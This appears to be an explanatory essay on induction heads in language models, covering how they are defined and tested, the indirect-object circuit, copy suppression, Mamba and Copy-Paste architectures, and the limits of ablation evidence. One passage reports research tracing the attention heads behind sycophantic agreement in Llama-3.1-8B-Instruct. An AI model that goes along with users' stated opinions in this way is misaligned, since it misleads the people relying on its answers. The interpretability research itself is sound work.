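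Another way to make the rule testable is to write prompts for which copying and another strategy give different answers. For example, a prompt could explain that "wug" means doubling and include "wug 3 = 6". For "wug 4", copying the answer from the most similar example gives 6, while applying the definition gives 8. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses prompts of this kind, comparing a model's scores for the two answers and then intervening on the parts of the prompt that support each one. If the model answers 8, copying the most similar example is the wrong explanation for that prompt, even if similarity is redefined afterwards.

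## Heads that pass the copying test and do other work

Researchers use the name "induction head" in two senses. Elhage and colleagues' mechanistic definition requires a head to copy by using an earlier head's output. Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition classifies heads by their prefix-matching and copying scores on repeated random tokens. Researchers still use versions of the behavioural test. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, repeats a sequence of 1,000 common tokens and scores each head by its attention alone.

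Variengien argued in *Some common confusion about induction heads* (2023) that many people confuse the two senses. A typical text introduces induction heads by describing the two-head circuit, then adds that they may account for most in-context learning. The description comes from toy models, while the claim about in-context learning concerns heads that Olsson and colleagues identified by their scores. Researchers haven't worked out the mechanism in large models, but a reader could easily conclude that they have.

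### What a high score leaves open

Variengien argues that the textbook two-head circuit is only the minimal way to build an induction head. Other circuits could match several tokens or work with positions, and even in a two-layer model the textbook circuit recovered only 35% of the loss. Since different mechanisms can produce the same scores, a high score doesn't show which one a head uses. Variengien considers it far too optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model by its scores on random tokens.

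Barez and colleagues agree that the mechanism gets more complex in larger models, but they think it keeps the same core principle of moving information between positions and using it to retrieve tokens after a repeated match. This is probably true, partly because the principle is so general. The circuit that finds a position first, through Q-composition, fits it as well as the two-head circuit does.

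The copying test uses random tokens, which leave a head with little to do except copy. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated work on ordinary text and fall back on copying when nothing else helps. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described might be one of these. For such a head, a score on random tokens would measure what it does without its usual input, and we would learn very little about its usual work.

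Scores can't identify a head's mechanism because several mechanisms can produce the same score. The fallback idea is an empirical claim that could be true of many heads or only a few.

### Why researchers keep the behavioural definition

It is hard to misjudge whether a head passes the behavioural test, because checking takes only its attention weights and its effect on the logits. The behavioural definition also still applies if we are wrong about the mechanism. When Elhage and colleagues corrected their composition diagram, anyone who had defined induction heads strictly by the original diagram would have had to reconsider the two heads that also read from a second first-layer head, even though their scores hadn't changed.

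A correct mechanistic definition, once we have one, is more useful than the scores because we can also use it to predict the effect of removing an earlier head.

### Supplying a position instead of an answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The circuit they found has 26 heads, including two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9 (layer number, then head number, both counting from 0). On repeated random tokens, both were among the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token.

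At the second "John", these heads attend to "went", which followed the first "John". The copying rule therefore predicts "went" after the second "John". But the model has to choose between the two names a few words later, and "went" is no help with that. The heads contribute to the choice in a different way:

1. At the second "John", the induction heads write information about where the first "John" was. Duplicate-token heads do the same by attending to the first "John" directly.
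2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the prompt.
3. Name mover heads attend to earlier names and copy them. The information from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

To find out what information the S-inhibition heads carry, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some of these sentences contained different names, and others had the positions of the two names reversed. The table gives the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one:

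| Information about the name | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The two names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone made the model assign a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one, but swapping the names alone did not. The researchers then patched the induction and duplicate-token heads together. Changing the position information in these heads' outputs did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but keeping their positions did less than 8% as much.

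Those percentages cover both types of head, but the induction heads also matter on their own. Without induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 and two fuzzier ones, the circuit's logit difference fell from about 3.1 to 0.97.

If this account is right and the model detects the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the introduction of the two names and the sentence in which John gives something away. With this sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

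Wang and colleagues say that the induction heads here perform a different function from the one originally described, but the heads find their target in much the same way. The researchers used path patching to trace the heads' keys to two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, as the two-head circuit requires, although they did not check the weights. So even good evidence about how a head finds a position doesn't show what later heads do with its output.

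Variengien adds that two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, score in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying. The behavioural definition therefore covers both heads that point to a position and heads that copy the answer.

### A head that changes roles within one prompt

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes another induction head that helps the model find an answer but doesn't supply it. A docstring is a description of a function, written inside the function's code. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has listed "load" and "size", each after the word "param". After the third "param" should come "files".

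The latest-match rule gives the wrong answer, because "size" followed the previous "param". Head 1.4 attends to "size" there, as an induction head would. Two heads in the last layer then use this information to find the argument after "size" in the function's definition, and they copy "files".

In the definition itself, head 1.4 also attends from the comma after "size" back to "size" and writes information about that name at the comma. Another head then moves this information to "files". Head 1.4 is acting here as a fuzzy previous-token head, since its attention spreads over several recent tokens.

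To see what determines the head's role, the researchers used short prompts in which the same token appeared before and after three different words. When that token was "param", head 1.4 showed the induction pattern, attending to the word after the first "param". When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon" and "oil", it attended only to the default token at the start of the text and seemed to be inactive. The current token doesn't fully determine the role, since adding an equals sign just before the second comma brought back the induction pattern.

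Other researchers later checked whether the model depends on these behaviours. They forced head 1.4 to attend only to the default token at the position where each behaviour should matter. On prompts that called for induction, the model's top prediction was correct 25% of the time, down from 93%. On prompts that called for fuzzy previous-token attention, the average probability of the right token fell from 0.87 to 0.40. The head also had a third role, attending from the indentation of one line to a deeper indentation earlier in the code. Blocking this attention reduced the probability of the right token from 0.55 to 0.11.

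Head 1.4 might score low on the standard test even though it performs induction at "param". The test uses random tokens, and most of these have no special role in code, like "lemon" and "oil", where the head is inactive. Variengien states that a head with the two-head mechanism also meets the behavioural definition, but head 1.4 may be an exception. The researchers believe it relies on a previous-token head in the first layer, though they are less confident of that part of the circuit.

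### Attending to a token to make it less likely

Given "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 Small predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that suppressing such repeats is the head's main role on ordinary web text.

Head 10.7 compares the model's current prediction with the tokens in the text, whereas an induction head compares the current token with the token before each possible source. When McDougall and colleagues used each token's output direction as the query, its QK circuit gave the highest score to that token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. Its OV circuit does the opposite of copying. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most.

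On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small can look like an induction head. At the second A, induction heads in earlier layers predict B. Since B is already in the text, head 10.7 should attend to it and lower its logit. Attending to B raises the head's prefix-matching score, even though the head need not have compared the two As. Its copying score is negative, which distinguishes it from an induction head. Of all the heads in GPT-2 Small, it ranked highest for lowering the logit of the repeated token. Olsson and colleagues had already seen heads of this type in large models.

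McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the head's work copy suppression explains. They kept only its negative effect on the tokens it attended to, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

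Each $D$ is the average KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original ones. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. The researchers can't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly, but they tested their description on general web text, a much broader test than repeated random tokens.

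Some researchers nevertheless identify induction heads by prefix matching alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this choice by citing an experiment that pruned a model's heads in order of copying score, lowest first. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. This suggests that nearly all heads do some copying, so a high copying score doesn't single out induction heads. But a strongly negative score, like that of head 10.7, can rule a head out.

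*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for training examples that promote induction heads. Its method worked less well when it used only prefix matching, which is another reason to measure more than attention.

Copy suppression also makes ablations harder to interpret. When a copying head is removed, head 10.7 has less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this kind of compensation to head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10. Some other heads start to copy the name only when the usual ones are missing. A small drop after removing an induction head is therefore weak evidence that it did little copying.

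### Heads that use the context but score low

In a reply to a comment on his post, Variengien describes another way to measure how much a head relies on context. The model reads a text as usual, except that one head receives a version in which the distant part comes from another, randomly chosen text. If the loss rises sharply, the model depends on that head's use of distant context. Some heads in GPT-2 Small were important by this measure but had low induction scores. Variengien doesn't know whether they perform some form of induction that might work only on natural text, or do something else.

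The heads in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) have a clearer function. Sycophantic agreement is a model's tendency to go along with an opinion in the prompt. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers identified ten heads that carry opinions from the prompt. Only 7 of the model's 1,024 heads passed their thresholds for both prefix matching and copying, and the researchers conclude that the opinion heads are not induction heads. The opinion heads also carry an opinion when it shares no tokens with the answer it implies, which literal copying can't explain.

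### Correct examples without a general rule

Testing a head on ordinary text avoids the problems of random tokens, but a few examples may not show how the head behaves on a new one. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention to years stops at 1986 is one such case. Researchers first knew it as a line-width head, which attends from one newline to an earlier one and helps work out the current line's length. Luger and colleagues looked at a wider range of text and found that it also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year. Someone who had seen only the words and years might have called it a previous-token head.

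The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three functions, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that it does three different things. One head can combine unrelated functions because its output has many dimensions, so it can write each result in a different direction and later layers can separate them. A single neuron writes in only one direction, so distinguishing its functions also requires other neurons.

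The feature pairs for a single year, such as 1776, did not reveal the cutoff after 1986. The explanation for 1776 may be entirely correct, but it involves a feature for "776", so it gives no information about "987", the second half of a year the head largely ignores. Likewise, knowing why an induction head attends to "ley" after "Durs" doesn't tell us which other pairs of tokens it will match.

### Are most induction heads still mainly induction heads?

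Chris Olah, who worked on both Anthropic papers, thinks most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, although they may do some other things as well. He bases this on looking at their behaviour on many random examples of text, which he acknowledges he hasn't done rigorously.

Olah is also wary of narrow tests. He once studied how language models do arithmetic by testing them only on arithmetic expressions, and he began to find several interesting explanations. Those explanations failed when he returned to the full range of training text, where the components often mainly did other things.

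Olah distinguishes between a head with several functions and a head that someone has described imprecisely. If we call a neuron a golden retriever detector and later find that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds of dog, the neuron still has one function, and only our description was wrong. Olah considers the discovery that an induction head matches several tokens to be a correction of this kind.

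Head 5.1 in GPT-2 Small is one example. When researchers altered natural text so that only one token matched instead of several, the head's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05. Head 5.5 kept a score of about 0.45. Head 5.1 still performs induction, but it needs more than one matching token.

Other evidence suggests that heads with a single function are rare. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. Its survey found that the top ten features seemed closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. One was head 6.9, which helps to steer the S-inhibition heads in the circuit for names. Its top ten features all involved induction, but ten is a small sample, so the head may have other functions that the survey missed. A head can have several roles and still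 be mainly an induction head, so the 90% figure doesn't contradict Olah.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares natural and repeated text more directly. The researchers measured how far each head's behaviour in GPT-2 Small departs from a prediction based on averages. On natural text, the induction heads ranked in the bottom third on this measure. On repeated text, the departure grew more for four of them (5.1, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) than for any other heads in the model.

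If these heads did complicated work on natural text and copied only as a fallback, we would expect larger departures there. The researchers' explanation is that natural text seldom contains the repetition the heads respond to. This fits Olah's view better than the fallback hypothesis, at least for these heads in GPT-2 Small, which is far smaller than the models Variengien was most concerned about.

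## Copying without the two-head circuit

Kim and colleagues tested an exact-matching predictor that follows the copying rule without a neural network, so following the rule doesn't require two attention heads. Neural networks can also follow it in other ways.

### Where other architectures connect A with B

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. State space models avoid this by processing the text in order and updating a summary of fixed size. They tend to be worse at copying, because the summary has to hold anything the model might need later.

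Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, compared an ordinary transformer with six cheaper designs. They trained small models on associative recall, a task with sequences like this one:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The letters are keys and the numbers are values. The answer is 3, as the copying rule predicts. The actual sequences had 32 pairs, with keys and values from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols.

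To find out where a model connects C with 3, the researchers replaced the first C with another token. The last C then had nothing to match, and the probability of 3 collapsed. Next they took the vector at one position from the intact run, just before the second layer, and put it into the corrupted run. The position at which this brings the answer back shows how far the first layer had got:

- At the 3, the first layer had already recorded that C came before it, as a previous-token head does.
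- At the last C, the first layer had already fetched the answer.
- At the first C, the first layer had done neither, so the second layer must make the connection.

For the largest models, the probability of the correct answer was:

| Design | Intact | First key corrupted | Restored at first key | Restored at value | Restored at last key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
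| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

The other two designs, H3 and BaseConv, stayed below 10% accuracy at every size. The transformer and Based store the association at the value, while Mamba and DeltaNet have the answer at the last key after a single layer, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

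Based alternates a low-compute form of attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with the few tokens before it in fixed proportions. It has no previous-token head, but a convolution can do the same job without attention. As Arora and colleagues point out, Olsson and colleagues had already shown that a model with one attention layer can learn induction if it also has a convolution over two tokens. The convolution gives the keys information about the previous token that they would otherwise lack.

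### Does Mamba have the circuit?

Each Mamba layer also begins with a short convolution, normally over four tokens. When the researchers removed it or cut it to one token, Mamba failed to learn the task, but with two tokens its performance improved sharply. They then examined the layer's internal steps by restoring only the convolution's output.

Ten of their Mamba models performed well enough to study. In nine of them, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the *next* key. In the example above, this brings C and 3 together at F's position. The rest of the layer then retrieves the 3 when C appears again. Arora and colleagues call this unusual but conclude that Mamba still performs induction, because it first associates the key with its value and later retrieves the value.

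Whether Mamba has "the circuit" therefore depends on how much the definition includes. Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't have the two-head circuit. It does have the two stages, but that is a much weaker claim, since many methods that get the right answer first connect C with 3 and then look up the 3. The two-stage definition still excludes some methods, such as Q-composition, which doesn't connect C with 3 until C appears again.

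The researchers also designed a task in which the key and value need not be next to each other. In their illustration, the model reads "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" and should answer "John". The literal copying rule would give "and", the word that followed the earlier "chicken". The actual sequences came from an artificial grammar with 20 symbols.

Most designs stored the association in the same place as before. Mamba without its convolution was the surprise. It had failed at associative recall, but here the largest version gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly more than Based at 92.2%. It also stored the association at the value, as the transformer does. (The grammar makes some pairs more likely than others, so part of any score on this task can come from guessing.)

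These were small models trained on artificial data, and a large Mamba model trained on ordinary text might work differently. Arora and colleagues cite a theoretical result that direct retrieval in state space models has a lower capacity than induction when the task is large enough. The mechanism should therefore eventually affect the output, so two models that use different mechanisms could perform equally well with a few pairs and very differently with many.

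### A transformer with a built-in copier

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave transformers a separate component for copying. This component, the Copy-Paste head, points to a position in the text and proposes the token there, whereas an ordinary transformer has to express every prediction through its output layer.

It gives each position $j$ in the text a weight $\alpha_j$, in the same way as an attention head. The proposed probability of a token is the sum of the weights at all the places where that token occurs:

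$$p_{\text{copy}}(t) = \sum_{j:\,x_j = t} \alpha_j$$

The model then mixes this proposal with its ordinary prediction:

$$p(t) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(t) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(t), \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s)$$

The number $c$ is the probability that the ordinary output layer assigns to an extra vocabulary entry meaning "copy". The number $s$ is the share of the Copy-Paste head's attention that goes to a sink, a default option for when nothing in the text is worth copying.

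Suppose the model reaches the second "Durs" with $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, so $\lambda = 0.81$. If the Copy-Paste head puts 95% of its weight on "ley" and the ordinary prediction gives "ley" 5%, the final probability is about 78%. The model learns when to copy through ordinary next-token training, without any labels for copying.

Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, with and without this component. They counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens was above 0.3. When a sequence of 64 random tokens was shown twice, the Copy-Paste models had 4 induction heads and the ordinary ones had 13 to 15.

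The models with fewer induction heads copied better. Copy-Paste models with full attention predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as the distance grew. At a total length of 2,048, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, compared with 10.8 for guessing evenly among all tokens. The copying rule had stopped working for this model, although the text was well within the length it had seen in training. A model's loss can be worse than that of an even guess if it still favours tokens that are common in ordinary text.

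Godey and Artzi conclude that the Copy-Paste head takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. That seems likely, but it doesn't mean the circuit's computation has disappeared. The Copy-Paste head matches a query with keys and selects the token to copy, as an induction head does, but the count leaves it out. For it to point to "ley", its key at that position has to indicate that "Durs" came before, so the rest of the model probably still needs something like a previous-token head.

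In one experiment, the researchers isolated the new component, the Copy-Paste head. They fine-tuned models to answer questions from a set of paragraphs, but blocked the question and answer from attending to those paragraphs in every ordinary attention layer. Only the Copy-Paste head could access the paragraphs. With five irrelevant paragraphs in the set, the models kept 90–97% of the accuracy they had with normal access. An ordinary induction head can't have found the answers, because it could not attend to the paragraphs. But the models were trained under this restriction, so the experiment shows what the Copy-Paste head can do, not how much it does in normal use.

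The component also changes how the rest of the model learns. During training, the ordinary output layer compresses a signal about the whole vocabulary into a much shorter vector. In models with 135 million parameters, this compression removed over 99% of the signal's size, while the Copy-Paste head preserved up to 85% at early positions. When the researchers stopped this signal from reaching the rest of the model, most of the benefit disappeared. The low number of induction heads could therefore come partly from different training and partly from the new component doing the copying instead.

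### The same data, different reliance on induction heads

Growing or looping a transformer's layers, like adding a component, can change how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. Another began with fewer layers and grew to 36 by duplicating its middle layers during training. The third applied one block of eight layers twice, so it had 28 distinct layers.

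Removing the heads that ranked highest for induction raised loss on later tokens and hurt the ability to learn a task from examples more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads came from heads that had already performed induction when the model was shallower.

A measurement of how much one transformer depends on its induction heads therefore may not apply to another, even one trained on the same text. The three models also gained different amounts from context, so they aren't a strict example of different mechanisms producing identical behaviour.

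### When removing a head changes nothing

A transformer can contain several heads that do the same job, which makes it hard to tell from an ablation what any one of them does. Suppose two induction heads each add 15 to the logit of B, and all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary otherwise have equal logits:

| Heads left in place | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| Both | over 99.99% |
| Either one | 98.5% |
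| Neither | 0.002% |

Together, the two heads do nearly all the copying, but removing either one alone lowers the probability by only 1.5 percentage points. Someone who tested them separately might therefore conclude that neither matters much.

The model that Singh and colleagues trained on handwritten characters behaved similarly. The strongest of its eight second-layer heads could do nearly the whole task alone, yet removing it lowered accuracy only slightly, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. But when each was the only second-layer head left on, two of these weaker heads still reached 75% and 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Singh and colleagues warn against relying only on removing heads, because a head can look useless when others make up for its loss.

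Each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task almost perfectly when it was the only one active from the start of training, though more slowly than all eight together. The model therefore doesn't need several induction heads, but having them seems to speed up learning. Which head becomes the strongest may depend partly on which one happens to learn first.

Other heads may also take over during training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* identified the training examples that did most to strengthen one induction head in each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. Excluding these examples slowed the head's development and repeating them sped it up, but its induction score eventually reached a similar level either way. In the smallest model, the other induction heads responded to these changes to varying degrees, but all continued to perform induction, and heads with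 other functions kept them.

The paper also reports preliminary observations that larger models can redistribute a mechanism across heads. If so, a falling score for one head doesn't mean that the model is copying less, because another head may have become stronger.

If a behaviour survives the ablation of a head, we can conclude that the head was not responsible for it only if nothing else could have taken over the head's function. Often something else can. When the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small were ablated, other heads made up for much of the loss. We can learn from such a result that the model can produce the behaviour without the head, but not what the head was doing before we removed it.

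If every ablation without an effect counts as hidden backup, no result can show that a head is unimportant. GPT-2 Small, for instance, copied slightly better without its top induction head. Other heads may have taken over its copying, or it may have done little copying in the first place. To support the first explanation, researchers would have to find the other heads and show that copying fails when all of them are removed. They would also need the usual ablation controls, since removing many heads at once can damage almost any ability.

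### Copying by subtraction

Redundant heads still use the same method, but Singh and colleagues also describe a model that solved the task in a quite different way. Throughout training, they forced one of its second-layer heads to attend only to the wrong label. The model still learned the task, by copying both labels from the sequence and then subtracting the wrong one.

This "anti-induction" head never attends to the token that the model should copy, so it would get a prefix-matching score of zero even though the model's answers are correct. Singh and colleagues sometimes saw the same method develop without being forced when the whole task had only two possible labels. They suspect that with more labels, a half-learned version works too unreliably for training to build on.

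Subtraction works only because each sequence in the task has just two candidates, so it would be of little use to a language model on ordinary text. But language models can also have more than one way to copy. Llama-2-7B, for example, can copy an English word through its tokens or through its meaning.

### What each description predicts

The copying rule describes the outputs of a particular model on different texts. If we remove a head or replace an attention layer, we have a different model, and the rule gives no reason to expect that it will or won't still copy. The circuit does make predictions about such changes. The first three rows below come from the model that Singh and colleagues studied, in which each first-layer head can affect where the second layer attends or what it copies:

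| Change | Prediction from the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the three previous-token heads, but keep what the second layer copies | Matching fails | Accuracy falls from 99.99% to 69.87% |
| Remove the same three heads, but keep where the second layer attends | No change | 99.85% |
| Remove the other five first-layer heads, but keep where the second layer attends | No change | 34.27% |
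| Use only one attention layer | No induction | One-layer models fail, unless a convolution supplies the previous token |
| Corrupt the first A, then restore the vector at B | Copying returns | It returns in the transformer and in Based, but not in Mamba |

The first two results agree well with the circuit. The previous-token heads affect where the second layer attends but hardly affect what it copies. The accuracy of 69.87% is still above chance, so something else in the model must contribute to the match.

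The third result contradicts the textbook circuit, in which the induction head reads the token to copy directly from its embedding. In this model, other first-layer heads help prepare the label for copying, an example of V-composition. Without them, the second layer attends to the same places but often gives the wrong label. We could not have found this mismatch with the textbook circuit by testing the copying rule, because the rule was correct for the intact model.

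We can answer other questions without knowing how the model works inside. If a text contains "cheese Tuesday" and we change it to "cheese Friday", the rule predicts that the model will now favour "Friday" after the next "cheese". We can test this through a website, without access to the model's weights. We can also calculate how often copying alone would give the right next token in a collection of text, as Kim and colleagues did.

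The behavioural test is also better than counting induction heads for telling which of two models copies more reliably. Godey and Artzi's ordinary models have more induction heads than their other models but copy less reliably, as measured by their higher loss on repeated random tokens.
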